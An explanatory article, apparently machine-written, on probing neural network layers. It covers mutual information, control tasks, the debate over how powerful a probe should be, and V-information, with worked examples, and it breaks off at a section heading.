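# Usable information relative to what a network's later layers can compute

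## What does it mean for a hidden layer to contain information?

Usable information is the part of the information in some data that an observer with limited means can use. In research on neural networks, the data are usually the network's intermediate results, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The observer tries to recover a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often report findings such as "layer 8 encodes part of speech". This can mean that the numbers at layer 8 differ in some way, however intricate, between nouns and verbs. It can also mean something stronger, that a particular observer could use the difference to tell them apart. Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has an exact measure only for the weaker claim.

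### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's vector of numbers and computes a new one. The new vector is that layer's representation of the network's input, or its hidden state. For a given representation, the later layers are the part of the network that takes it as input.

A language model begins by cutting a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a vector for each token in a table. From there on nearly all large models use one design, the transformer, which keeps a vector for every token and revises them all, layer by layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one transformer layer (or block) as four operations on a running state h:

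1. a = Attention(Norm(h))
2. ĥ = h + a
3. m = MLP(Norm(ĥ))
4. next h = ĥ + m

Norm stands for normalisation, which brings every token's vector to a standard size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama models, which divides the vector by its length and then multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then returns a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original width. The small model in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*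 (2026) has a middle vector four times as wide as the running state. Llama adds a third matrix that acts as a gate.

Because operations 2 and 4 only add to the running state, the state at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, another normalisation and matrix turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

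Because of the normalisation, doubling every number in h leaves the input to the attention step practically unchanged. A fact encoded only in the length of h would therefore be missing from that input. It could still have an effect through the addition in operation 2, because adding the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

Transformer designs vary. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition (see the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). Some frontier models have recently replaced the single running state with several parallel streams, called hyper-connections. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses four streams, with learned weights that set how much of each stream goes into an attention or MLP step and how much of the result returns to it. The representation at a given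 depth in such a model consists of several vectors, and studying only one may miss information in the others.

### Probes

Researchers usually test what a representation holds by training a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from the representation alone. They start with texts in which people have labelled the property, such as each word's part of speech. They run the texts through the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and save the vectors from one layer. They then train the probe to turn each vector into a probability for every label, and score it on texts it wasn't trained on.

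Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used almost the simplest possible probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies softmax. They tested the layers of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for five properties, including part of speech (17 tags), named entities and the sentiment of a sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) instead used deep networks as probes. They trained fifty networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

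Accuracy is one way to score a probe, but information theory uses log loss. For one word, the log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, measured in bits. A probe that gave the correct label probability 1 has a loss of zero. The loss is one bit at probability 1/2 and two bits at 1/4, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a probe that is confident in a wrong label has a large loss.

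### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose that one word in four is a noun, and that a forecaster knows this and nothing else. The best forecast is 25 per cent for "noun" every time. It costs 2 bits whenever a noun turns up and 0.415 bits otherwise, which makes 0.811 bits on average. No other fixed forecast does better; a forecaster who always says 50 per cent loses a full bit per word. That lowest average loss is the entropy of the label:

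H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible labels y, and p(y) is how often each occurs. Textbooks also describe entropy as average surprise.

Now let the forecaster see a feature X that splits the words into two equal halves. In one half there are no nouns. In the other, every second word is a noun. The forecaster loses nothing on the first half and one bit per word on the other, so the average drops to 0.5 bits. This is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The mutual information is the drop itself:

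I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits

With a representation R in place of X, this looks like a good definition of how much a layer contains about a property, and Pimentel and colleagues proposed that probing should aim to estimate it. A probe's expected log loss equals H(Y|R) plus a penalty for the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. Because the penalty is never negative, the entropy of the label minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part of speech at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had a loss of 0.23 bits. By this estimate, BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

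### What a layer can do to information

Mutual information obeys a theorem called the data processing inequality. For any function f,

I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so f(X) cannot contain any information about Y that X lacks. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* distinguishes functions that rename values one to one, which leave mutual information unchanged, from functions that merge values, which can reduce it. In the noun example, swapping the names of the two halves preserves the 0.311 bits, while giving both halves the same name removes them all.

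A layer of a trained network is normally a deterministic function of its input, so by the data processing inequality, its output cannot have more mutual information with part of speech, or with anything else, than its input has. If the layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, no mutual information is lost either.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. Single components can still lose information, since normalisation discards length and attention averages. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that these components are not injective on arbitrary vectors, but a language model's inputs are finite strings of tokens, and the proof applies to those.

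The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. With the usual smooth components, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of landing in the set where the final states coincide, and the proof also shows that no finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps can move the weights into it. The states at earlier layers, taken over all token positions, must also be distinct, because the final state is a function of them.

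They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, above the collision threshold of 0.000001. The theorem doesn't rule out collisions in a model deliberately built to have them, such as one that gives two tokens the same vector. It also doesn't cover components that are not smooth or weights rounded to coarse values, though the rounded models they tested produced no collisions.

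This result makes mutual information an awkward measure of what a layer contains, because every layer, taken over all positions, has exactly as much information about every property as the prompt does. A graph of information against depth is therefore flat. The theorem also holds at initialisation, so a transformer with random weights contains as much information about grammar as the trained model. Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for BERT by assuming that no two of its vectors coincide. They inferred that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation. Hewitt and colleagues started from the same inequality and concluded that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate.

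Measured figures are not flat, because real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. If BERT's vectors are all distinct, each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT cannot hold less information than fastText. Yet for Turkish part of speech, the probe on BERT lost 0.36 bits and the probe on fastText 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the link from BERT vector to word with limited data, which kept their probes from extracting all the information present.

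Mutual information does not measure that difficulty. For example, given four nouns and four verbs, all equally frequent, one layer might assign them eight different numbers, positive for nouns and negative for verbs, while another assigns them the numbers 1 to 8 in random order. Each word gets its own number in both layers, so both carry the full bit of information about part of speech. A probe can read the label from the first layer by checking the sign, but for the second it typically needs a table with an entry for each word, and seeing six of the words helps it very little in labeling the other two. In an extreme example from Hewitt and colleagues, a representation that assigns a unique integer to every sentence has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls the inequality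 sound in theory but very unintuitive in practice, since the purpose of a model like BERT is to make a sentence more useful to whatever processes it next.

### The encrypted message

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate what Shannon's mutual information leaves out with an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. They also use the example of RSA, a cipher in which anyone may know the encryption key. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched the intercepted text, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But an analyst with a week and no secret key can easily learn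 the topic from the plain text and cannot learn it from the encrypted text.

Everyone sees the same encrypted text. The officer who holds the key can recover the plans from it, as can the imaginary eavesdropper with unlimited time, but the analyst can learn nothing from it. Whether the text "contains" the plans therefore depends on who is reading it and what that reader can compute. Shannon's measure is always implicitly defined for the reader with unlimited time.

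An outsider trying to read hidden states is in a milder version of the analyst's position. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Injectivity guarantees a single right answer, but they say it is difficult to compute efficiently. Their most accurate setting recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, using 27.5 seconds of computation per token and full access to the model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues have a faster method, but it also runs the model again on candidate tokens until the states match, which a probe consisting of one matrix does not do.

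Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point about brains in *Use and usability*. The signals that leave the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. One could say that the retina represents the object if the decoder is specialised enough, as the rest of that person's brain is. A third party with limited computing power could not identify the object from the same signals. They write that any claim that information is in a usable format rests on assumptions about what its decoder can do.

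Xu and colleagues build those assumptions into their measure, V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen set of functions can extract. Many researchers choose linear functions, partly for convenience and partly to approximate what the next stage of processing could extract. Pimentel and colleagues suspected that people who prefer simple probes really wanted to know whether "downstream consumers" of a representation could easily use its structure. In a neural network, those consumers are the later layers, and anyone with the model's weights can write down every operation they perform. The rest of the network could therefore take the place of the linear functions.

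## Why do researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be?

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the representation. If a probe with a thousand hidden units predicts part of speech from a layer, the layer may encode part of speech explicitly, or the probe may have worked it out from simpler information, such as the identity of the word. Researchers have proposed several rules for how powerful a probe may be. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) groups them under linearity, easy extraction and maximum information.

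### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, argued for linear probes because an image classifier's last layer is itself a linear classifier followed by softmax. The layers before it therefore have to produce a vector from which a linear classifier can predict the class. A probe of the same form, attached to an earlier layer, measures how close that layer's output is to such a vector. Linear probes are also easy to train well because their log loss is a convex function of the weights. Training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the score doesn't depend on a lucky run.

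Alain and Bengio knew that mutual information cannot grow from one layer to the next. To illustrate the problem, they compare a photograph of a lion with hexadecimal code for the same lion. By their account, the code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape. They concluded that a network turns its input into forms convenient for computation, and a linear probe can detect this progress even though mutual information doesn't increase.

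In a test on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the error of a linear probe fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. Part of that fall could come from the probes themselves, because the number of features they received grew from 256 to 2,048, which gave them more weights to fit. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six blocks that all had 1,024 features.

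The argument for linear probes is strongest for the last layer, because training pushes that layer directly towards linear separability. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues repeat an objection that Saphra and Lopez had made the year before: if training doesn't push a middle layer to be linearly readable, there is little reason to expect that it will be. They cite evidence that BERT stores a word's position in the sentence along a spiral, which is not the arrangement that a linear probe assumes.

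### The random-network test

Researchers turned to MLP probes to detect nonlinear patterns, but these probes produced high scores even on untrained networks. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units to compare trained LSTMs with one whose weights were left at their random initial values. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read text one word at a time, and most language models used them before the transformer.

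When trained on all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the probe predicted part of speech with 93.8 per cent accuracy from the untrained network and 96.9 per cent from a language model trained on 63 million sentences. Giving each word its most frequent tag scores 89.9 per cent, so the untrained network had supplied useful context. Zhang and Bowman then cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent. Accuracy fell to 94.8 per cent with the trained model. With the untrained network it fell to 74.5 per cent, well below the 81.8 per cent that choosing the most frequent tag achieves with the same data.

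Their explanation was that random weights mix the neighbouring words into each vector in a fixed way, so a large probe with plenty of examples can work out which words are nearby and memorise the tags that go with each combination. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word, chosen from about a thousand fairly common ones. Probes did this better on the untrained network than on any trained one, so training had made the exact neighbours harder to identify even though it made grammar easier to read.

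The result fits the theorem that a transformer with random weights loses no information about its prompt. A strong enough probe with enough data can therefore recover the property, whether or not the network has learned anything about it. Alain and Bengio had seen a milder version of this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Before any training, its random layers cut a linear probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. Comparing a trained network with a random one guards against crediting training with such effects, but it doesn't show how much of a score is due to the probe itself.

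### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure directly how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, roughly matching the frequencies of the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

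They probed the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 made of LSTMs. The figures are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on part of speech and by more than 21 points on random tags. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small advantage on part of speech may come from its capacity, and that probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large for this property. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, sets some of the numbers to zero at random during training. It did not reliably make the MLPs more selective on part of speech. They did become more selective with a smaller hidden layer, fewer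 training sentences, or weight decay, which penalises large weights.

The second task, which tested a harder property, was to find each word's head, the word on which it depends in the grammar of the sentence. In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of vectors with one matrix, found 89.0 per cent of the heads, with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP found 92.3 per cent but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher may choose an MLP for it and tune its settings for selectivity.

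Hewitt and Liang's selectivity score can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), and earlier studies had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents part of speech better. But selectivity is higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, a probe can more easily identify the word there and use that as a shortcut to its tag.

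### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues reached the opposite rule in their paper on information-theoretic probing. The argument runs as follows.

1. The aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a property Y.
2. The entropy of the label minus a probe's expected loss is a lower bound on that quantity.
3. Of two probes, the one with the lower expected loss gives the closer estimate. Its size doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.
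4. A researcher should therefore use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

If this is right, it removes Hewitt and Liang's worry about whether a high score means that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict the property from R only if R contains the information needed to predict it.

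They then followed the definition to an uncomfortable place. If no two of BERT's vectors coincide, a function BERT⁻¹ turns the vectors back into the sentence S, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(S;Y) ≥ I(BERT(S);Y) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S));Y) = I(S;Y)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. BERT's vectors for a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues write that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical", since the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

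They proposed that probing could still measure the gain, which is the information about the property in a contextual vector minus the information in a vector that depends only on the word. With perfect probes, the gain equals what the rest of the sentence reveals about the property once the word is known, so it too describes the language rather than the network.

With real probes, BERT's gain over fastText on part of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages, and zero or negative in the other six, including Turkish. For the labels of grammatical dependencies, such as "subject" or "object", the gain was positive in all eleven and largest in English, at 12 per cent of the label's entropy. Pimentel and colleagues took the negative values, which are impossible under the theory, as a sign that the field needs a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract, and left developing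 one to others. They warned that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

Hewitt and colleagues accepted the mathematics but not the premise that probing should measure mutual information. In their view, a network is useful when it makes a property of a sentence more accessible, and mutual information doesn't measure accessibility. They treat the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. For a linear probe, the hypothesis is that the property lies along directions in the vector space. An unlimited probe involves no such hypothesis, and its success adds little to what was already known about the sentence.

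The case for limiting a probe's power seems stronger if the question is about a particular network, because a quantity that is the same at every layer cannot show the differences between layers that interpretability researchers want to measure. Pimentel and colleagues still have a point against treating a failed linear probe as proof that a property is missing, since the failure shows only that a linear function could not find it.

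### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also criticised Hewitt and Liang's measure of a probe's power. The ideal solution to a control task needs no learned weights. It looks up the word in the training data and returns its tag, or returns the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a good probe of language shouldn't memorise words, since people learn them that way. The random tags also remove the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but its control tag never changes.

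The two camps interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often tagged singular names ending in "s" as plurals, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and that the linear probe did this less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, and so drawing a distinction that the representation did not make. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must misread the representation more often in total.

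The claim that only the probe can learn a control task is also open to question, because the same linear probe's control accuracy varies with the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's results, this control accuracy (calculated as accuracy minus selectivity) is 75.7 per cent on an untrained network, 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent on its second. The control score thus measures how easily a word's identity can be read from the representation as well as how much the probe can memorise.

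The same assumption caused a problem in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its method, which prompts a language model for the tags, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper resolves the conflict by questioning whether randomness keeps a representation from carrying the information a control task requires.

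Hewitt and Liang's control changes the labels, whereas Pimentel and colleagues' control replaces the representation with a simpler one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues from theory and experiment that the two controls are equivalent, provided the control is random. If so, switching from one to the other would not resolve the disagreement about probe size.

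### Reporting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues propose using probes of many sizes rather than looking for one correct size. They argue that researchers who care only about accuracy end up doing ordinary part-of-speech tagging and learn about the sentence rather than the representation, while those who care only about simplicity get absurd results, because the simplest probes do best with a vector that merely identifies the word. They instead train probes of different complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and one representation is clearly better than another only if its frontier is higher throughout.

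They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which roughly measures how large the matrix is. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels across the training set, trained the probe on them and counted how many it could reproduce. This score reflects pure memorisation, because each occurrence of a word gets its own label and the probe is scored on its training data. Hewitt and Liang instead give every occurrence of a word the same random label and score the probe on new text.

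With probe complexity measured by nuclear norm, probes predict part of speech better from fastText or word identifiers alone than from BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a lookup table gets 86 per cent of English part-of-speech tags right, which leaves a contextual model little room to show an advantage.

They therefore turned to parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence and so recover the whole tree. They compared frontiers by hypervolume, which here is the area under the curve. In English it was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, fastText stayed slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25. Some of the dispute about probe size therefore arose because researchers had tested properties so simple that a probe could predict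 them almost from the word alone.

A frontier between accuracy and complexity still depends on how complexity is measured. Limiting a linear probe's rank restricts what it can represent, while penalizing its nuclear norm only steers training towards smaller matrices. Pimentel and colleagues warn that this choice affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find, and they call the measurement of complexity a "very open problem". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and complexity into one measure by counting both the probe and its errors in bits.

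### The question in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks have become routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation actually encodes a property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset, because a probe could label "walk" correctly just by remembering that it is a verb.

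Newer studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only where in the reasoning a state came from.

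One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their counterparts trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes therefore detect something besides position, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model could detect it too.

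Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shifts attention from the size of the probe to the meaning of its score. For a numerical property, researchers often report R², the share of the property's variance that the probe's predictions explain. Garg places this score between a floor, the R² that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the R² that the full input can reach:

share of headroom recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

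When the data change, a probe's raw score can fall even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary studies, then probed them for the total weight that the studies deserve. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82 per cent of the range between them, up from 78 per cent.

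Garg also revisited four well-known probing studies of language models, which covered geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims hold up against a baseline computed from the input text, but the text largely explains the results behind others.

Garg uses both linear and nonlinear probes on the small transformers, and both kinds of method to estimate the floor and ceiling. The choice between them matters less as a result, since a stronger method can raise the floor and ceiling along with the score. It still matters because the ceiling covers everything that can be predicted from the input, however difficult the prediction might be for the network, and because an estimate of the ceiling that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

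### A limit from outside the network

All these rules leave out the computations that read the layer under study. Alain and Bengio come closest, because they take the linear form from the network's own last layer, but they apply it to layers whose output doesn't go directly into that last layer. In a transformer, the next operations are attention, which draws on many tokens, and an MLP wider than the running state. Most of these probes use only one or two tokens. The probe with ten hidden units that did well on selectivity is also tiny compared with the MLP, so it could miss a property that the next layer can easily use. The best of fifty deep networks could instead recover something that no later layer can use.

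Selectivity doesn't correct for this, because a probe's ability to memorise random tags has no fixed relation to what the later layers can compute. A probe's complexity on a Pareto plot has no fixed relation to it either, unless someone marks where the network's own operations fall on the complexity axis. Hewitt and colleagues write that a researcher should choose the family of functions for "theory-external reasons", which leaves the decision to the experimenter. Pimentel and colleagues noted in 2022 that none of the earlier work on easy extraction discusses how the model uses the information, and they proposed giving the probe the same architecture as one of the network's components.

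## How does V-information measure what a limited observer can use?

V-information is the number of bits a chosen observer gains from a representation. The researcher specifies the observer as a set of functions. V-information has the same formula as mutual information, except that both entropies are limited to the predictions the observer can make.

### Definitions

Let R be a representation and Y a property. A forecasting function f takes a vector r and returns f[r], a probability for every label. It also accepts a null input, ∅, which stands for not seeing the representation. Let V be the set of functions that the observer may use. Xu and colleagues call V a predictive family if it meets a condition called optional ignorance. This condition requires that whenever some function in V returns a forecast P, V also contains a function that returns P for every input, including ∅.

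V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family achieves without the representation, and conditional V-entropy is the lowest that it achieves with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y|R) = inf E[ −log₂ f[R](Y) ]

E is the average over the data, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that the functions in V reach or approach. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

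For a linear probe, V contains every function of the form softmax(Wr + b). This family satisfies optional ignorance because setting W to zero makes the probe ignore its input and give the same forecast, determined by b, every time. To estimate the V-information, a researcher trains the probe once on the real vectors and once with every vector replaced by a constant, such as the zero vector. The estimate is the second probe's log loss on new data minus the first's.

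Without optional ignorance, V-information could be negative. Suppose that half of all words are nouns and that V contains a single function. It forecasts "noun" at 50 per cent when it sees nothing, at 90 per cent when the first entry of the vector is positive, and at 10 per cent otherwise. If that entry is unrelated to whether the word is a noun, the function's average loss is 1 bit per word without the vector and 1.74 bits with it, so the formula gives −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance prevents this by requiring V to include a function that forecasts 50 per cent whatever the vector is.

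Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an MLP that takes two inputs. If its first matrix is random and frozen, the matrix mixes the inputs, and the MLP cannot ignore one in favour of the other. If the matrix is trainable, training can set the weights on the unwanted input to zero. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, note that most neural models easily meet the condition, provided none of their parameters are frozen. An observer made of fixed layers may therefore not meet it.

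### Basic properties

Xu and colleagues prove three properties.

1. **Monotonicity.** If a family U contains every function in V, then H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y) and H_U(Y|R) ≤ H_V(Y|R). An observer with U can use any function that an observer with V can, so its lowest loss cannot be higher.
2. **Non-negativity.** Take any f in V and let P be its forecast from ∅. By optional ignorance, V contains a function that returns P for every vector. This function has the same loss with the representation as f has without it, so H_V(Y|R) ≤ H_V(Y) and the V-information is at least zero.
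3. **Independence.** Suppose that R and Y are independent. For any one vector r, f[r] is a single forecast, and r gives no clue about Y, so the expected loss is that of making this forecast every time. By optional ignorance, V can also make it from ∅, so the loss is at least H_V(Y). Averaging over all vectors gives H_V(Y|R) ≥ H_V(Y). Together with non-negativity, this makes the V-information exactly zero.

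Monotonicity applies to the two entropies but not to their difference. In the earlier example with nouns, an observer with every possible function gets 0.311 bits, the mutual information. Without the feature, an observer who can forecast only 0 or 50 per cent must forecast 50 per cent, because a forecast of 0 has infinite loss when a word is a noun. The V-entropy is therefore 1 bit. With the feature, this observer forecasts 0 for the half of the words that contains no nouns and 50 per cent for the other half, and loses 0.5 bits on average. The V-information is therefore 0.5 bits, which is more than the mutual information.

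The limited observer gains more because its initial forecast is worse, as it cannot predict the true 25 per cent. This anomaly disappears when both families can reproduce the overall label frequencies, a condition Ethayarajh and colleagues state when comparing a small family with a larger one. H_V(Y) then equals the ordinary entropy H(Y) for both, so enlarging the family cannot reduce V-information, and mutual information is its upper limit. Linear-softmax probes meet this condition because they include the constant b. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) use H(Y) directly in the definition and prove that this makes no difference in their setting.

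### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If V contains all functions, V-information equals mutual information, because the observer can forecast the true probabilities for every vector and so reduce the expected loss to H(Y|R).

For a numerical property, an observer could be restricted to forecasts shaped like a normal distribution with a variance of ½ and a mean that is a linear function of r. The negative log of that density is the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels when the two entropies are subtracted, which gives

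I_V(R→Y) = Var(Y) × R²

where R² is the score of the best linear regression. The units are nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The linear function needs an intercept, because without one the observer couldn't forecast the same non-zero mean for every vector, as optional ignorance requires.

Xu and colleagues call this quantity unnormalised R², and without normalisation it can exceed the mutual information. If a property Y has variance 4 and regression on R explains a quarter of it, the V-information is 1 nat. If R and Y are also jointly normal, their mutual information is only 0.14 nats. Measuring Y in units ten times smaller multiplies the V-information by 100 and leaves the mutual information unchanged. This happens because the observer's predictions have a fixed variance, so the observer again cannot match the overall distribution of Y.

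### A worked example with two bits

Suppose a layer stores two independent fair bits, a and b, each as +1 or −1, and the property Y is whether they differ.

| a | b | Do they differ? | a + b | Size of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −2 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the entropy of Y is 1 bit. Together, a and b determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is also 1 bit.

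A linear-softmax observer gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁a + w₂b + c. Let s be +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The log loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−sz)) in every case. No choice of weights gets the average below 1 bit:

1. The loss is a convex function of sz. By Jensen's inequality, its average is at least as high as its value at the average of sz.
2. The average of sz is w₁E[sa] + w₂E[sb] + cE[s].
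3. Since s = −ab, and a² and b² are both 1, sa = −b and sb = −a. The averages of −b, −a and s are all zero, so the average of sz is zero for any weights.
4. At sz = 0, the loss is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

An observer who always predicts 50 per cent also has a loss of 1 bit. Both V-entropies are therefore 1 bit and the V-information is zero, although the layer contains everything needed to answer.

The same observer can still reach 75 per cent accuracy. With z = 1 − a − b, it is wrong only when both bits are −1. There z is 3, so it gives the wrong answer a probability of 95 per cent. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than always predicting 50 per cent. A linear probe can therefore have accuracy well above chance while its family has no V-information, because log loss penalises confident errors.

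An observer with two rectified hidden units (units that replace negative numbers with zero) can solve the problem. The first unit computes max(0, a + b) and the second max(0, −a − b). Their sum is the absolute value of a + b, which is 0 when the bits differ and 2 when they match. The output z = k(1 − sum) equals k for "yes" and −k for "no", so the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)) in all four cases. The loss is 0.45 bits for k = 1 and 0.01 bits for k = 5, and approaches zero as k grows. The V-information for this family is therefore 1 bit, although no function in it reaches zero loss.

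### How computation can create V-information

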